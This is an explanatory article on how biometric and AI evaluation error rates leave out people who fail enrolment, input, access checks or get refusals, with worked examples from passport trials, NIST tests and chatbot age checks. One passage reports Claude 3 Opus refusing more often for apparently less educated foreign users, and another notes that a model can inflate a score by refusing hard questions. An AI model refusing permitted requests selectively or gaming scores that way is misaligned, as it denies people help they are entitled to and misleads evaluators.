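The strictest check brings the false non-match rate to zero but turns away three-quarters of the people. Without retries, a stricter check can never reduce the total number turned away, because people whose images would have failed to match are turned away either way, and each refused image that would have matched adds one more person to the total.

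People who fail a quality check can try again, which is the usual justification for having one. A retry is most useful to typical users who had bad luck, such as someone who blinked and whose second photo will probably be better. It is least useful to people with a lasting difference that the check treats as a defect. Someone whose eyelid never opens fully, for example, will produce much the same photo each time.

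NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* measures how well image-quality software identifies the photos that will fail to match. NIST takes webcam photos of travellers arriving at airports and compares them with good application photos, using 15 accurate recognition algorithms. It sets the threshold so that 1% of these comparisons fail, discards the images with the lowest quality scores, and recomputes the error rate. With perfect quality scores, discarding the worst 1% would leave no errors.

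The software comes nowhere near that. Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST* gives the company's result from August 2025, the best of 56 algorithms in this scenario: after NIST discarded 5% of the images, the false non-match rate was still 0.30%. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests* also puts Daon first on that set of photos. In a batch of 10,000 images, 100 would fail at the start. Discarding 500 leaves 9,500, of which about 29 fail, so the discarded images include about 71 that would have failed and 429 that would have matched. An airport that applied this check without retries would turn away roughly 529 people instead of 100, and could report that its false non-match rate had dropped by 70%. (NIST discards 5% to test the software and doesn't recommend that airports do so.)

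Improvements in recognition can make the problem worse if nobody revisits the quality threshold. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency showing that poor scores do not always predict matching failure. A threshold chosen for older software may exclude people whom the current software could recognise.

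Some groups may also have their images wrongly refused more often than others. In 2020, Biometric Update's *A year later and UK passport biometric face scan system still favors* described a photo checker for British passport applications that rejected more pictures of women with darker skin than of anyone else. In 2024, NIST added an analysis of its overall quality score by sex and region of birth.

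### The UK passport trial

The best-known example of people missing from a biometric error rate comes from a British plan for national identity cards. From April to December 2004, 10,016 volunteers sat in a booth while an operator recorded their face, irises and fingerprints, and then tried to verify their identity. The UK Passport Service's *Biometrics Enrolment Trial* (2005) divides them into a quota sample of 2,000 people chosen to match the national population, a sample of 750 disabled people (the Passport Service had originally wanted 1,000), and 7,266 others recruited in and around the enrolment centres.

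The last column below combines the published enrolment and verification rates. The iris figure for the quota sample, for example, is 1 − 0.90 × 0.96.

| Biometric | Sample | Enrolled | Verified, once enrolled | Turned away at either stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Quota | about 90% | 96% | 14% |
| Iris | Disabled | 61% | 91% | 44% |
| Fingerprint | Quota | nearly 100% | 81% | 19% |
| Fingerprint | Disabled | 96% | 80% | 23% |
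| Face | Quota | nearly 100% | 69% | 31% |
| Face | Disabled | 98% | 48% | 53% |

The Passport Service warns against comparing one biometric with another, since it did not design the trial for that, but the disabled and general-population samples can be compared within each biometric. For irises, the gap between their failure rates is 5 percentage points at verification alone and about 31 points when enrolment failures are included. Of the 750 disabled participants, about 290 never got an iris reference. If all the others had gone on to verify, only about 40 more would have failed.

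The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Someone without a reference would fail every verification.
- The enrolled people who tried to verify were typical of everyone who enrolled.
- Each person had one attempt. This seems to have been the rule, as the Passport Service recommends allowing further attempts in future.
- The verification failures include both unusable samples and wrong rejections, so there is no separate failure-to-acquire rate to add.

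Allowing more attempts at verification would probably reduce the 14% and the 44%, but not below the 10% and 39%, approximately, who had failed to enrol. Sampling error matters little here, since the Passport Service puts it at 2.2 percentage points for the quota sample and 3.6 for the disabled sample. The participants were all volunteers, which is a bigger problem. The quota sample presumably also included some disabled people, in which case the gap between disabled and non-disabled people was wider than these figures show.

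Everyone in the quota sample enrolled at least one biometric, and only 0.62% of the disabled sample enrolled none. A scheme that accepted any one of the three biometrics would therefore have excluded far fewer people than one that required iris enrolment.

### What went wrong in the booth

The Passport Service designed the trial to test the process, not to explain the failures, but its staff noticed several causes, many of which had little to do with irises or fingerprints. Every wheelchair user could enter the booth, but large wheelchairs could not get close enough to the camera. Some people with physical impairments or learning disabilities had trouble holding the right position for the face camera, and 31% of the disabled participants found it difficult to position themselves for the iris camera. The iris camera gave operators no feedback, so when it failed they often couldn't tell why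 or suggest what to change.

The fingerprint software allowed people with missing fingers to enrol using the fingers they had, but people who had all their fingers could not enrol at all if scarring made some of their prints poor. The Passport Service recommended treating the two cases alike. A developer could fix this exclusion by changing the enrolment policy, without improving the sensor or the matching software.

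Some failures were probably temporary, such as those of people with an eye infection or a bandaged finger. Others had no obvious explanation. Black participants and people aged 60 or over had lower iris enrolment rates than other participants, and the Passport Service called for further trials to find out why.

Disabled people also succeeded much less often at face verification (48% against 69%), but the Passport Service says disability was not a factor. Most of the disabled participants were tested in a mobile centre that toured the country, where poor lighting affected everyone's results. A tester who had recorded each person's disability but not the location would have wrongly attributed the gap to disability. The mobile centre also makes the iris gap harder to interpret, since it might have affected iris verification too, though the Passport Service does not suggest that it did.

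In the trial, 39% of disabled participants failed to enrol by iris. At that rate, about 3.5 million of the UK's 9 million disabled citizens would have had no iris reference. This estimate is rough, because the sample may have had a different mix of impairments from the disabled population. Still, the iris results are hard to reconcile with the view of Disability Matters Limited, a consultancy that worked on the trial, that only a small amount of further work would make the service free of barriers for disabled citizens.

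The trial also had an independent assessor from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2004). The laboratory had run its own biometric product test a few years earlier, testing seven systems on 200 volunteers in an ordinary office setting. *Biometric Product Testing Final Report* (Mansfield, Kelly and colleagues, 2001) lists failures to enrol separately from matching errors. The iris system failed to enrol 0.5% of the volunteers, or one person, and an optical fingerprint system failed to enrol 2%.

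The iris failure rate was 0.5% in the office and about 10% in the passport trial's quota sample. These rates are too far apart for either to describe irises in general. The equipment and the people both differed. A failure-to-enrol rate is specific to a system, policy and test crew, so a buyer who expects other conditions needs another test.

### A rejection rate of 0.14%

Current products can have very low published error rates. In July 2024, the FIDO Alliance (2024) certified iProov's Dynamic Liveness with a false reject rate of 0.14%. The product compares a selfie with the photo on a passport or driving licence. The certificate is valid until January 2028. Neither the certificate nor the product's entry in the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* gives a failure-to-enrol rate.

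Under the certification rules, the 0.14% includes any failures to acquire but not failures to enrol. (The iProov test used version 4.0 of the rules, and the details here are from version 4.1, which consists mostly of corrections.) Laboratories count a transaction as a false rejection if every attempt in it fails to produce a usable selfie. Enrolment here means extracting a usable reference from the photo on the document. After three unsuccessful enrolment transactions, the laboratory records a failure to enrol and recruits another person. If a laboratory needed 30 people to find 25 who could enrol, the false reject rate would describe only those 25, and readers could not tell from the published figures that five people had failed to enrol.

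The test crew is also unlikely to include many atypical users. This level of certification requires at least 25 people, who must be familiar with the system and motivated to succeed. A figure as low as 0.14% implies a larger test, with at least about 700 transactions, or 70 people at ten transactions each. Companies can opt for an additional test of group differences, with at least 245 people, which covers age, gender and skin tone. A company and a laboratory may agree to add other characteristics, but facial differences such as scars, birthmarks and paralysis are not on the standard list.

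Che (2026), in *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers*, points out that the iProov certificate has no separate results for people with facial differences. The published figures therefore don't show how well the product works for them. It may work well. Its liveness check, which is meant to show that a real person is present, uses coloured light, which could suit some of them better than a check that asks for a blink.

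Che also separates matching accuracy from the earlier problem of getting a camera to accept a face. In India, people whose eyes had been injured in acid attacks could not open bank accounts online because the application required a blink. They had valid documents, and software that matched faces perfectly would not have helped them. In April 2025 the Supreme Court of India ordered the central bank to require alternatives.

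Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* (2024) gives some evidence of how often such problems occur. Its survey received 60 usable responses from adults with facial differences. Among those who had tried automatic passport gates, 12% said the gates never worked for them, 23% said they worked occasionally and 23% said sometimes, while only 27% said they always worked. One respondent had what the standard calls a failure to enrol. They had a small, receding jaw and could not set up face unlock on a new phone because it kept asking them to raise their chin.

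The survey cannot provide an error rate comparable to the 0.14%. Respondents volunteered through social media, and people who had trouble with the gates were probably more likely to reply. The survey had no comparison group of people without facial differences. Its percentages also exclude people who had never tried the gates, perhaps because they expected the gates to fail. Face Equality International concedes most of these limitations and asks for further tests.

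Respondents often couldn't tell why a gate had refused them. The UK government's guidance, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, updated in November 2026, lists reasons unrelated to faces, such as a damaged passport chip, a missing travel permit or a security check. It also lists reasons related to faces, which are a change in appearance since the passport photo, not looking directly at the screen, and wearing a hat, headphones, a mask or glasses. It does not list the case of a traveller who looks like their photo and follows every instruction, but whose face the gate cannot process.

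## People and cases missing from an AI evaluation score

When a passport gate rejects a traveller, a tester could still record the attempt. AI evaluations usually skip the step where a person tries to use the service. The tester sends a list of questions straight to the model and averages the marks for its answers. The average therefore excludes anyone whom the service would not admit or whose speech it could not recognise.

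### Where people and cases drop out

| Point of loss | Example | Closest biometric counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Access | An age check rejects an adult, or the service lacks the person's language | Failure to enrol |
| Input | The transcriber returns nothing usable, or a photo of a letter is unreadable | Failure to acquire |
| Item selection | The tester removes questions on which annotators disagreed | Neither |
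| Refusal or abstention | The model declines, or replies that it does not know | Neither, though abstaining because of a poor input comes close to failure to acquire |
| Unparseable output | The scoring script cannot find the answer in the reply | Neither |
| Giving up | The person abandons the session | Failure to enrol during set-up, failure to acquire later |
| Grading | The grader cannot tell whether the answer is acceptable | Neither |

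Access failures resemble failures to enrol because they come before first use and tend to last. Someone who speaks only an unsupported language will probably still be unable to use the system next month.

Input failures are harder to count than failures to acquire, because a fingerprint reader records when it gets no usable print, while an AI system often records no error. When Whisper transcribed a pause as "Thank you for watching!", the system would have logged the transcription as successful. A tester therefore needs someone to compare recordings with transcripts, and a rule for deciding which transcripts are unusable. For example, a transcript could count as unusable if a reader cannot tell from it what the speaker wanted.

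Benchmark builders may ask several annotators to label each item and then remove the items on which they disagree, because a question without an agreed answer is hard to mark. This filtering happens only in the test, so real users will still send messages like the ones removed. Suppose a set has 1,000 items in standard English and 50 in a rare dialect that the annotators don't speak. If they agree on 95% of the standard items and 60% of the dialect items, 950 and 30 remain. The dialect's share falls from 4.8% to 3.1%, and the remaining 30 dialect items are probably the closest to standard English.

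Unparseable output can be the fault of the test or the system. A script may search for a single letter from A to D and find none because the model answered an Amharic question in a full sentence. A human reader would have understood the sentence, so marking it wrong understates what the model can do. But if another program had to read the output, the failure is real, and dropping the item from the score hides it.

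People who type slowly or have to repeat themselves are more likely to give up, so a study that analyses only completed sessions will tend to leave them out. Cases that graders can't decide may also come disproportionately from people who write unclearly. If graders can't decide on 5% of cases, the tester can calculate the score twice, counting those cases first as acceptable and then as failures, and report the resulting five-point range.

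### The overall failure rate

The overall failure rate is the share of intended users or cases without an acceptable result, exclusions included. It is the AI counterpart of the generalised false reject rate, and the formula has the same form. Write *a* for the share who fail at access, *i* for the share of the rest who fail at input, *r* for the share of usable inputs that the model refuses, and *w* for the share of its answers that are wrong. A user gets an acceptable answer only by passing every stage, so the overall failure rate *F* is

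F = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − i)(1 − r)(1 − w)

In this invented example, a voice assistant admits everybody, so *a* is zero. Speakers with impaired speech hold 10,000 sessions and other speakers hold another 10,000, with one question per session.

| | Impaired speech | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Fail at input | 3,000 (30%) | 200 (2%) |
| Refused | 700 (10% of 7,000) | 490 (5% of 9,800) |
| Wrong answer | 504 (8% of 6,300) | 559 (6% of 9,310) |
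| Acceptable answer | 5,796 | 8,751 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 92% | 94% |
| Overall failure rate | 42% | 12% |

The gap is 2 percentage points on answered questions and about 30 points overall. Speakers with impaired speech get fewer wrong answers, 504 against 559, because they get fewer answers of any kind. A developer who tracked complaints about wrong answers might conclude that the assistant works well for these speakers.

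The stage rates also show which stage the developer should work on. If the assistant understood speakers with impaired speech as often as it understands other people, the overall failure rate for these speakers would fall from 42% to 19%. Eliminating the model's wrong answers would lower it only to 37%.

Multiplying the rates is exact when each rate is measured on the sessions that reached that stage. The result can be far off when one team tests the transcriber on recordings and another tests the model on clean typed questions. In real use the model receives transcripts that contain errors, and its error rate on those may be much higher than 8%.

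### Age checks in front of chatbots

New child safety laws are making access a more serious obstacle. In September 2026 California enacted a law requiring chatbot operators to either determine every user's age or protect everyone as if they were minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires providers to offer several ways of checking age, including one that does not rely on government ID (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

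ChatGPT already sorts its users by age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates age from how long an account has existed, when it is active, how its owner uses it and what age they gave. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the restrictions meant for teenagers. An adult can have them lifted through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.

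Giving an adult the teen version differs from a failure to enrol because the account stays open and most requests still work. It still fails adults who want something the teen version restricts, such as help with a graphically violent scene in a crime novel. An evaluator who tests only the adult version will miss these cases.

OpenAI promised wrongly classified adults a fast and simple way to confirm their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode, some of whom resented handing over personal details to correct a guess. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, says that adults moved to teen mode by an updated prediction can verify their age at any time, but that verification isn't available to every account. It also tells people who cannot take a selfie to use a government ID, yet says that Persona, the verification service,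 matches the ID photo to a selfie. Someone whose face the software handles badly could therefore have the same problem with either method. Neither document gives an error rate for the age prediction.

When a user supplies only a selfie, software has to estimate age from the face. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, sets out the usual steps. The software finds the face, checks that it belongs to a live person, estimates an age and compares the estimate with a "challenge age" set above the legal limit. Anyone who seems younger than the challenge age must prove their age in another way. For a limit of 18 the challenge age is usually 25, so a 22-year-old faces a further check even if the software estimates their age correctly. With one vendor's software, raising the challenge age from 25 to 31 cut the share of under-age people who passed from 2.9% to 0.3%, but raised the share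 of adults wrongly challenged from 8.2% to 19.9%.

NIST tests software that estimates age on about eleven million photos and breaks down the results by sex, age and region of birth. In the first round, in 2024, one algorithm judged 84% of 17-year-old men born in West Africa to be 25 or older, compared with 6% of those born in Eastern Europe. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), updated in August 2025, includes the same developer's next version, which lowered the West African rate to 10%, but the rate for East Asian men of the same age was still 37%.

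Those errors let minors through. The opposite error, a false negative, excludes people who are old enough to pass but whom the software judges too young. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in NIST's May 2026 results, an algorithm from Entrust had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women, the lowest so far, and 12.8% for men, the second lowest. So even one of the best algorithms on this measure wrongly judges men too young about twice as often as women. The article also reports that gaps between groups are shrinking among the newest algorithms.

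Vendors often prefer to quote the average error in years. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in NIST's February 2026 results, an algorithm from the company ROC had the lowest average error for South Asian women (2.5 years), West African women (2.9) and West African men (2.5), but ranked 12th and 13th for East Asians. The British company Yoti cites an error of 1.71 years, but that figure is for white men aged 18 to 30, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that average error is the wrong measure for an age check because it does not show how many estimates are far too high.

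AI evaluators could easily copy NIST's practice of printing, beside each average error, the share of images that the algorithm failed to process. An algorithm from Jumio failed on 4.3% of border photos of people aged 18 to 24, roughly 10,200 images, so its average error of 5.6 years covers only the other 226,033. For most algorithms, the share rounds to zero. But NIST uses stored photos rather than live sessions, so its figures don't measure how many people fail to take an acceptable selfie.

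### Systems that abstain when unsure

A classifier, which sorts inputs into fixed categories, can compute a confidence score for each prediction and withhold predictions that score below a threshold. Researchers call this selective classification and call the share of cases that get a prediction the coverage. For example, a hospital might use software to read X-rays but send those with low confidence scores to a radiologist.

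In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested the method on five datasets in which models can learn a misleading shortcut. In the X-ray set, the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead and miss untreated patients. The researchers trained ordinary classifiers, grouped the cases by correct label and by whether the shortcut feature was present, and then raised the confidence threshold step by step.

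Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained much less or even lost:

- On pairs of sentences, where the model judged whether one followed from the other, halving the coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.
- On photos of celebrities, where the model judged hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as coverage fell.
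- On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

A model can become less accurate by dropping its least confident predictions. In an invented group of 100 cases, a model is right on 60 but confident about only 20 of those, and wrong on 40 but confident about 30 of those. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, 50 predictions remain and only 20 are right, so accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. A misleading shortcut can produce this pattern, because the feature the model has learned to rely on is present in cases it gets wrong, and its confidence stays high.

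Jones and colleagues also calculated how the groups would have fared if the same numbers of right and wrong predictions had fallen on them at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse than that for the worst groups. When the researchers instead trained models to have similar accuracy across groups from the start, abstention helped every group. Such training requires group labels, which developers often don't have.

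Even the improvement from 65% to 75% is less than it seems, because the accuracy figure leaves out cases where the software made no prediction. If the worst group's coverage also fell to one half, correct predictions would drop from 65% to 37.5% of all the group's cases. Whether that is bad depends on what happens to the remaining cases. A radiologist who reads them promptly may do better than the software, but a chatbot user who gets no answer may have nobody else to ask.

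*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points to studies in which a model's uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so the model withholds more predictions from them. In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), researchers set models that predict pupils' answers to abstain on 20% of cases. The models abstained at similar rates by gender (19–22%), but more often for older year groups (22–29%) than for younger ones (15–18%). The researchers did not call this unfair, since the older pupils' answers were harder to predict. That is a reasonable explanation, but older year groups still get fewer predictions.

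Few tests would find such a gap in a small group. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), researchers typically check the fairness of abstention only for broad groups.

A chatbot's "I don't know" may be a habit from training rather than the result of a confidence threshold, so the accuracy curves that Jones and colleagues found may not apply to language models. There is other evidence that non-answers affect some groups more than others. Claude 3 Opus, for example, refused more often when a question seemed to come from a less educated foreign user. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examined omissions about authors rather than users, and found that models left out authors' names more often for some races and genders. Even when the input included the correct name, white men had the lowest omission rate in every model, or one statistically indistinguishable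 from the lowest.

### How benchmarks score a missing answer

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 10. Its score is 80% if the tester counts refusals as wrong and 89% if the tester leaves them out. Counting refusals as wrong rewards guessing, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Leaving them out lets a model raise its score by refusing questions that are difficult for it, including ones from people it often misinterprets.

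Bias benchmarks include some questions that a model should decline to answer because it has too little information, such as which of two people stole something when the text mentions only their race and income. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies its bias score by one minus the model's accuracy on these questions. If a model correctly declines 98% of the time, its bias score is multiplied by 0.02, so the result will be close to zero even if every answer in the other 2% follows a stereotype.

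Models declined so often in these tests that comparisons between subgroups also became unreliable. The difference between subgroups was near zero for every model, while the ratio often had no finite value. For example, if a model picks the favourable answer twice in 1,000 questions for one subgroup and never for another, the difference is 0.2 percentage points and the ratio is infinite. A reader who saw only the difference could easily take it as proof of equal treatment. The researchers concluded that the results support only limited claims about fairness on ambiguous questions.

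### Objections to counting everyone

**Some refusals are correct.** A chatbot should refuse to help with a poisoning, and "I don't know" is the best reply to a question that nobody can answer. An overall failure rate that counted these as failures would favour models that answer when they should refuse. Testers can avoid this by grading refusals as they grade answers and counting only the unjustified ones in *r*. If half the refusals in the voice assistant example were correct, the overall failure rates would fall from 42% to 39% and from 12% to 10%, so most of the gap would remain. Graders will sometimes disagree about which refusals are justified, especially when safety filters are involved. Testers can still publish refusal rates by group before settling those cases, as *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* does with omitted names.

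**A general-purpose model has no fixed target population.** A fingerprint lock serves the staff of one office, but people use the same chatbot for homework, contracts and medical questions in dozens of countries. No single overall failure rate could describe all of that. A tester can, however, state a population for one use and report each group's rate separately, so that readers can apply their own mix. If *p* is a group's share of the population and *F* is its overall failure rate, then

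F = p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + …

The voice assistant fails in about 13% of sessions on a general helpline if 1% of callers have impaired speech, and in about 24% at a stroke clinic if 40% do. Hanaoka and colleagues face the same problem with age checks, where one algorithm wrongly passed 2% of 14-year-olds and 30% of 20-year-olds as 25 or older. They publish the rate for each year of age and advise anyone testing a working system to use a realistic mix of ages. Neither step helps groups that nobody thought to list, so the objection is partly right.

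**Usage logs omit people who never try the system.** Someone who heard that a voice assistant doesn't understand people like them may never call it. The tester has to recruit from the intended population rather than from existing users, as the UK Passport Service did with its quota sample. Some people will still decline to take part, and simulated users are a poor substitute for them. But the tester can count those who declined and calculate limits on the failure rate for the whole population. Suppose 20% of the intended population never try the service, and the failure rate among the rest is 12%. The rate for the whole population is then about 10% if the service would have worked for everyone who stayed away, and about 30% if it would have failed for all of them. Asking even a sample of them why they stayed away, and inviting them to try the service once, would narrow that range. Some will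 have no use for a voice assistant, and the tester should remove them from the target population and report how many there were.

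## Error rates by group and the summaries made of them

Even when a tester counts everyone, the average failure rate can fall while a small group's results get worse. Suppose 10,000 users each make one request to a service. The service fails on 40% of requests from a group of 200 users, 2% of the total, and on 1% of requests from the other 9,800. That makes 80 failures in the small group and 98 among everyone else, an average failure rate of 1.78%.

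The developer then updates the service, which raises the small group's failure rate to 60% and lowers everyone else's to 0.5%. There are now 120 failures in the small group and 49 elsewhere. The average failure rate falls to 1.69%, so a developer who tracked only that number would call the update an improvement.

If a group makes up a share *p* of users and its failure rate rises by *d* percentage points, the average stays the same when everyone else's rate falls by

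d × p / (1 − p)

For a group of 2%, an improvement of about 0.4 points for everyone else is enough to cancel out a rise of 20 points.

The average failure rate limits how high a group's failure rate can be, but the limit is only useful for large groups. No group can have more failures than there are in total, so its failure rate can't exceed the average divided by its share of users. With an average of 1.78%, the rate for a group with 20% of users is at most 8.9%. For a group with 2% of users it could be as high as 89%, and for a group with 1% it could be 100%.

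### NIST's study of face recognition

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured such gaps for NIST by running 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos, and pictures taken at border crossings. The mugshots came with each person's race. For the other three sets, the researchers used country of birth as a rough proxy and kept to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

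False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the good-quality application portraits, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. The rates were usually two to five times higher for women than for men, and were higher for children and old people. Some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces. This fits the idea that software makes fewer errors on the kinds of face it saw most in training, though the researchers did not investigate causes.

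False non-match rates differed less, usually by a factor below 3, and which groups had higher rates depended on the type of photo. In mugshots, which police take with a standard set-up, Black people had the lowest rates, and Asian and American Indian people had higher ones. In the lower-quality border photos, rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

The two errors also hurt different people. Someone a gate wrongly rejects can often try again. A false match at a locked door is mainly a problem for the building's owner, but in a search for visa fraud it could lead to a false accusation or deportation.

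The choice of which strangers to compare can hide a group's errors, just as averaging over users can. Grother and colleagues cite a US government study in which false match rates were about a hundred times higher when testers paired strangers of the same age, sex and race than when they paired people at random. Random pairs are mostly easy to tell apart, since few algorithms would confuse a young man with an elderly woman. An impostor who borrows a passport will presumably choose one from somebody similar, so the rate for random pairs is far too optimistic.

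Grother and colleagues refused to average their results across algorithms, a practice they compared to averaging the temperatures in Montreal and Miami. A buyer normally uses one algorithm and needs the results for that one. An average would hide, for example, that some search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches between groups.

*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that different algorithms had taken the lead on various benchmarks in NIST's September 2026 results, but the differences between groups persisted.

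### Why one threshold gives groups different error rates

Most biometric systems apply the same threshold to everyone. This causes unequal error rates if the software tends to give one group higher scores than another. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running summary of its results, says such score differences can occur when a group is under-represented in the training images.

In a hypothetical system, images of two different people score an average of 30 in group A and 35 in group B. Two images of the same person score an average of 85 in group A and 90 in group B. All four sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and the threshold is 65.

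| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate, common threshold of 65 | 0.023% | 0.135% |
| False non-match rate, common threshold of 65 | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| False match rate, separate thresholds of 65 and 70 | 0.023% | 0.023% |
| False non-match rate, separate thresholds of 65 and 70 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Equal error rate | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A shift of five points makes the false match rate almost six times as high in group B, because so few scores between strangers come near the threshold that a small shift multiplies the number that reach it. The same shift lowers group B's false non-match rate. Grother and colleagues mention an earlier study of four algorithms that found this combination in mugshots, with more false matches and fewer false non-matches for African Americans than for white people. A tester who reported only false non-matches would conclude that the system favoured group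 B.

Setting a separate threshold for each group removes the gap from the test results, but not from any real system with one threshold. Grother and colleagues complain that most academic studies make roughly this mistake by fixing the false match rate instead of the threshold. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) applies one threshold to everyone, following Part 10 of the ISO/IEC testing standard, which covers demographic groups. It also reports results with separate thresholds for comparison with older work, but warns that these are overly optimistic about fairness.

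The last row of the table is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. It is a popular way to sum up a biometric system in one number. Here it is the same for both groups because it is measured at a different threshold for each (57.5 for A and 62.5 for B). Part 1 of the ISO/IEC standard, which covers testing in general, deprecates the equal error rate and other single-number summaries. Testers who still want an overall figure must base it on the actual system's needs, such as the consequences of each error and the level of security, and must explain how they derived it.

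An operator could use a different threshold for each group, but the system would then have to know which group each person belonged to, and an impostor might claim to belong to the one with the looser threshold. Raising the common threshold to 70 would cut group B's false match rate to 0.023%, but it would also increase the share of group A wrongly rejected from 2.3% to 6.7%.

### Differences and ratios

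A group differential can be either a difference or a ratio. ISO/IEC give the example of a false non-match rate of 10% in one group and 20% in another, which is a gap of 10 percentage points or a factor of 2. The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders:

| | Failure rate, better-served group | Failure rate, worse-served group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 points | 10 |
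| System Y | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 |

System X has the larger ratio between the groups' error rates, and system Y has the larger difference. Both groups are much better off with X, so a buyer who chose the system with the smaller ratio would choose the worse system for both.

Ratios also depend on whether the tester counts failures or successes. The two groups' success rates are 99.9% and 99% in system X, a ratio of about 1.01, and 90% and 80% in system Y, a ratio of 1.125. So X looks fairer than Y when the tester counts successes, but less fair when the tester counts failures, where the ratios are 10 for X and 2 for Y. The difference between the groups' rates is the same size either way.

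The difference between two groups' error rates, multiplied by the number of attempts, gives the number of extra errors, so even a tiny difference can matter a great deal if there are enough attempts. For example, false match rates of 0.001% for one group and 0.1% for another differ by less than 0.1 percentage points. But if software searches a database by comparing a photo with a million others one by one, it will wrongly match someone from the first group with about 10 people and someone from the second group with about 1,000.

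Changing the threshold can also make a system fairer by one measure and less fair by the other. In the invented system with groups A and B, raising the common threshold from 65 to 75 would shrink the difference in false match rates from 0.11 points to 0.003 but increase the ratio from about 6 to about 9.

People drew very different lessons from NIST's 2019 study partly because error rates can be low for every group and still differ by a large factor. SIA (2020), a security industry trade association, argued that the study confirmed that face recognition worked far better across racial groups than people had widely reported. Critics could point to error rates that differed between groups by factors of 10 and 100. These two readings are compatible. If a report gives each group's error rate, readers can work out whichever measure they need.

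### Summaries for more than two groups

With many groups, testers often want one number for the whole set. In Part 10, ISO/IEC offer two. One is the largest error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The geometric mean of *n* rates is the *n*th root of their product:

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose three groups have an error rate of 0.1% and a fourth has 1%. The geometric mean of the four rates (the fourth root of their product) is 0.178%, so the highest rate is 5.6 times the mean. If all the groups had the same rate, this ratio would be 1.

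The other summary is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It compares every group with every other group and adds up the gaps:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2n² × mean rate)

Only pairs that include the fourth group have a gap. Counting each pair in both directions, there are six such pairs, each with a gap of 0.9, so the gaps sum to 5.4. The mean rate is 0.325, and 2 × 16 × 0.325 is 10.4. The Gini coefficient is therefore 5.4 / 10.4, or 0.52. A coefficient of 0 would mean that all groups have the same rate.

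With four groups, the highest possible Gini coefficient is 0.75, so some testers apply a small-sample correction, multiplying by *n* / (*n* − 1). This raises 0.52 to 0.69. NIST describes its Gini column as the mean absolute difference divided by the mean, without the usual factor of one half. Taken literally, that formula would give about 1.04 instead of 0.52. A Gini coefficient is hard to interpret unless the tester says which version it is.

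The next table applies the measures to some other invented systems.

| System | Error rates of the four groups | Mean | Largest minus smallest | Largest over geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% | 0.325% | 0.9 points | 5.6 | 0.52 |
| Q | 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.775% | 0.9 points | 1.8 | 0.22 |
| R | 10%, 10%, 10%, 20% | 12.5% | 10 points | 1.7 | 0.15 |
| S | 0%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% | 0.3% | 1 point | no finite value | 0.63 |
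| T | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1% | 0 points | 1 | 0 |

System R scores better than P on both of the summaries in Part 10, although even R's best-served groups have ten times the error rate of P's worst-served group. System Q also scores better than P, although it has a high error rate for three groups instead of one. A developer could turn P into T, which has perfect scores, by making the system worse for three groups without improving it for any group.

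In system S, one group has no errors, so the geometric mean is zero and the ratio has no finite value. A tester might replace the zero with a small number, but then the ratio depends on the number chosen. It is 18 with 0.001% and 32 with 0.0001%. The zero may also be due to chance. If the group's true error rate is 0.1%, a test with 500 independent comparisons has a 61% chance of producing no errors. The Gini coefficient stays finite, but if three of the four groups have no errors, it equals 0.75 whether the fourth group's error rate is 0.001% or 100%.

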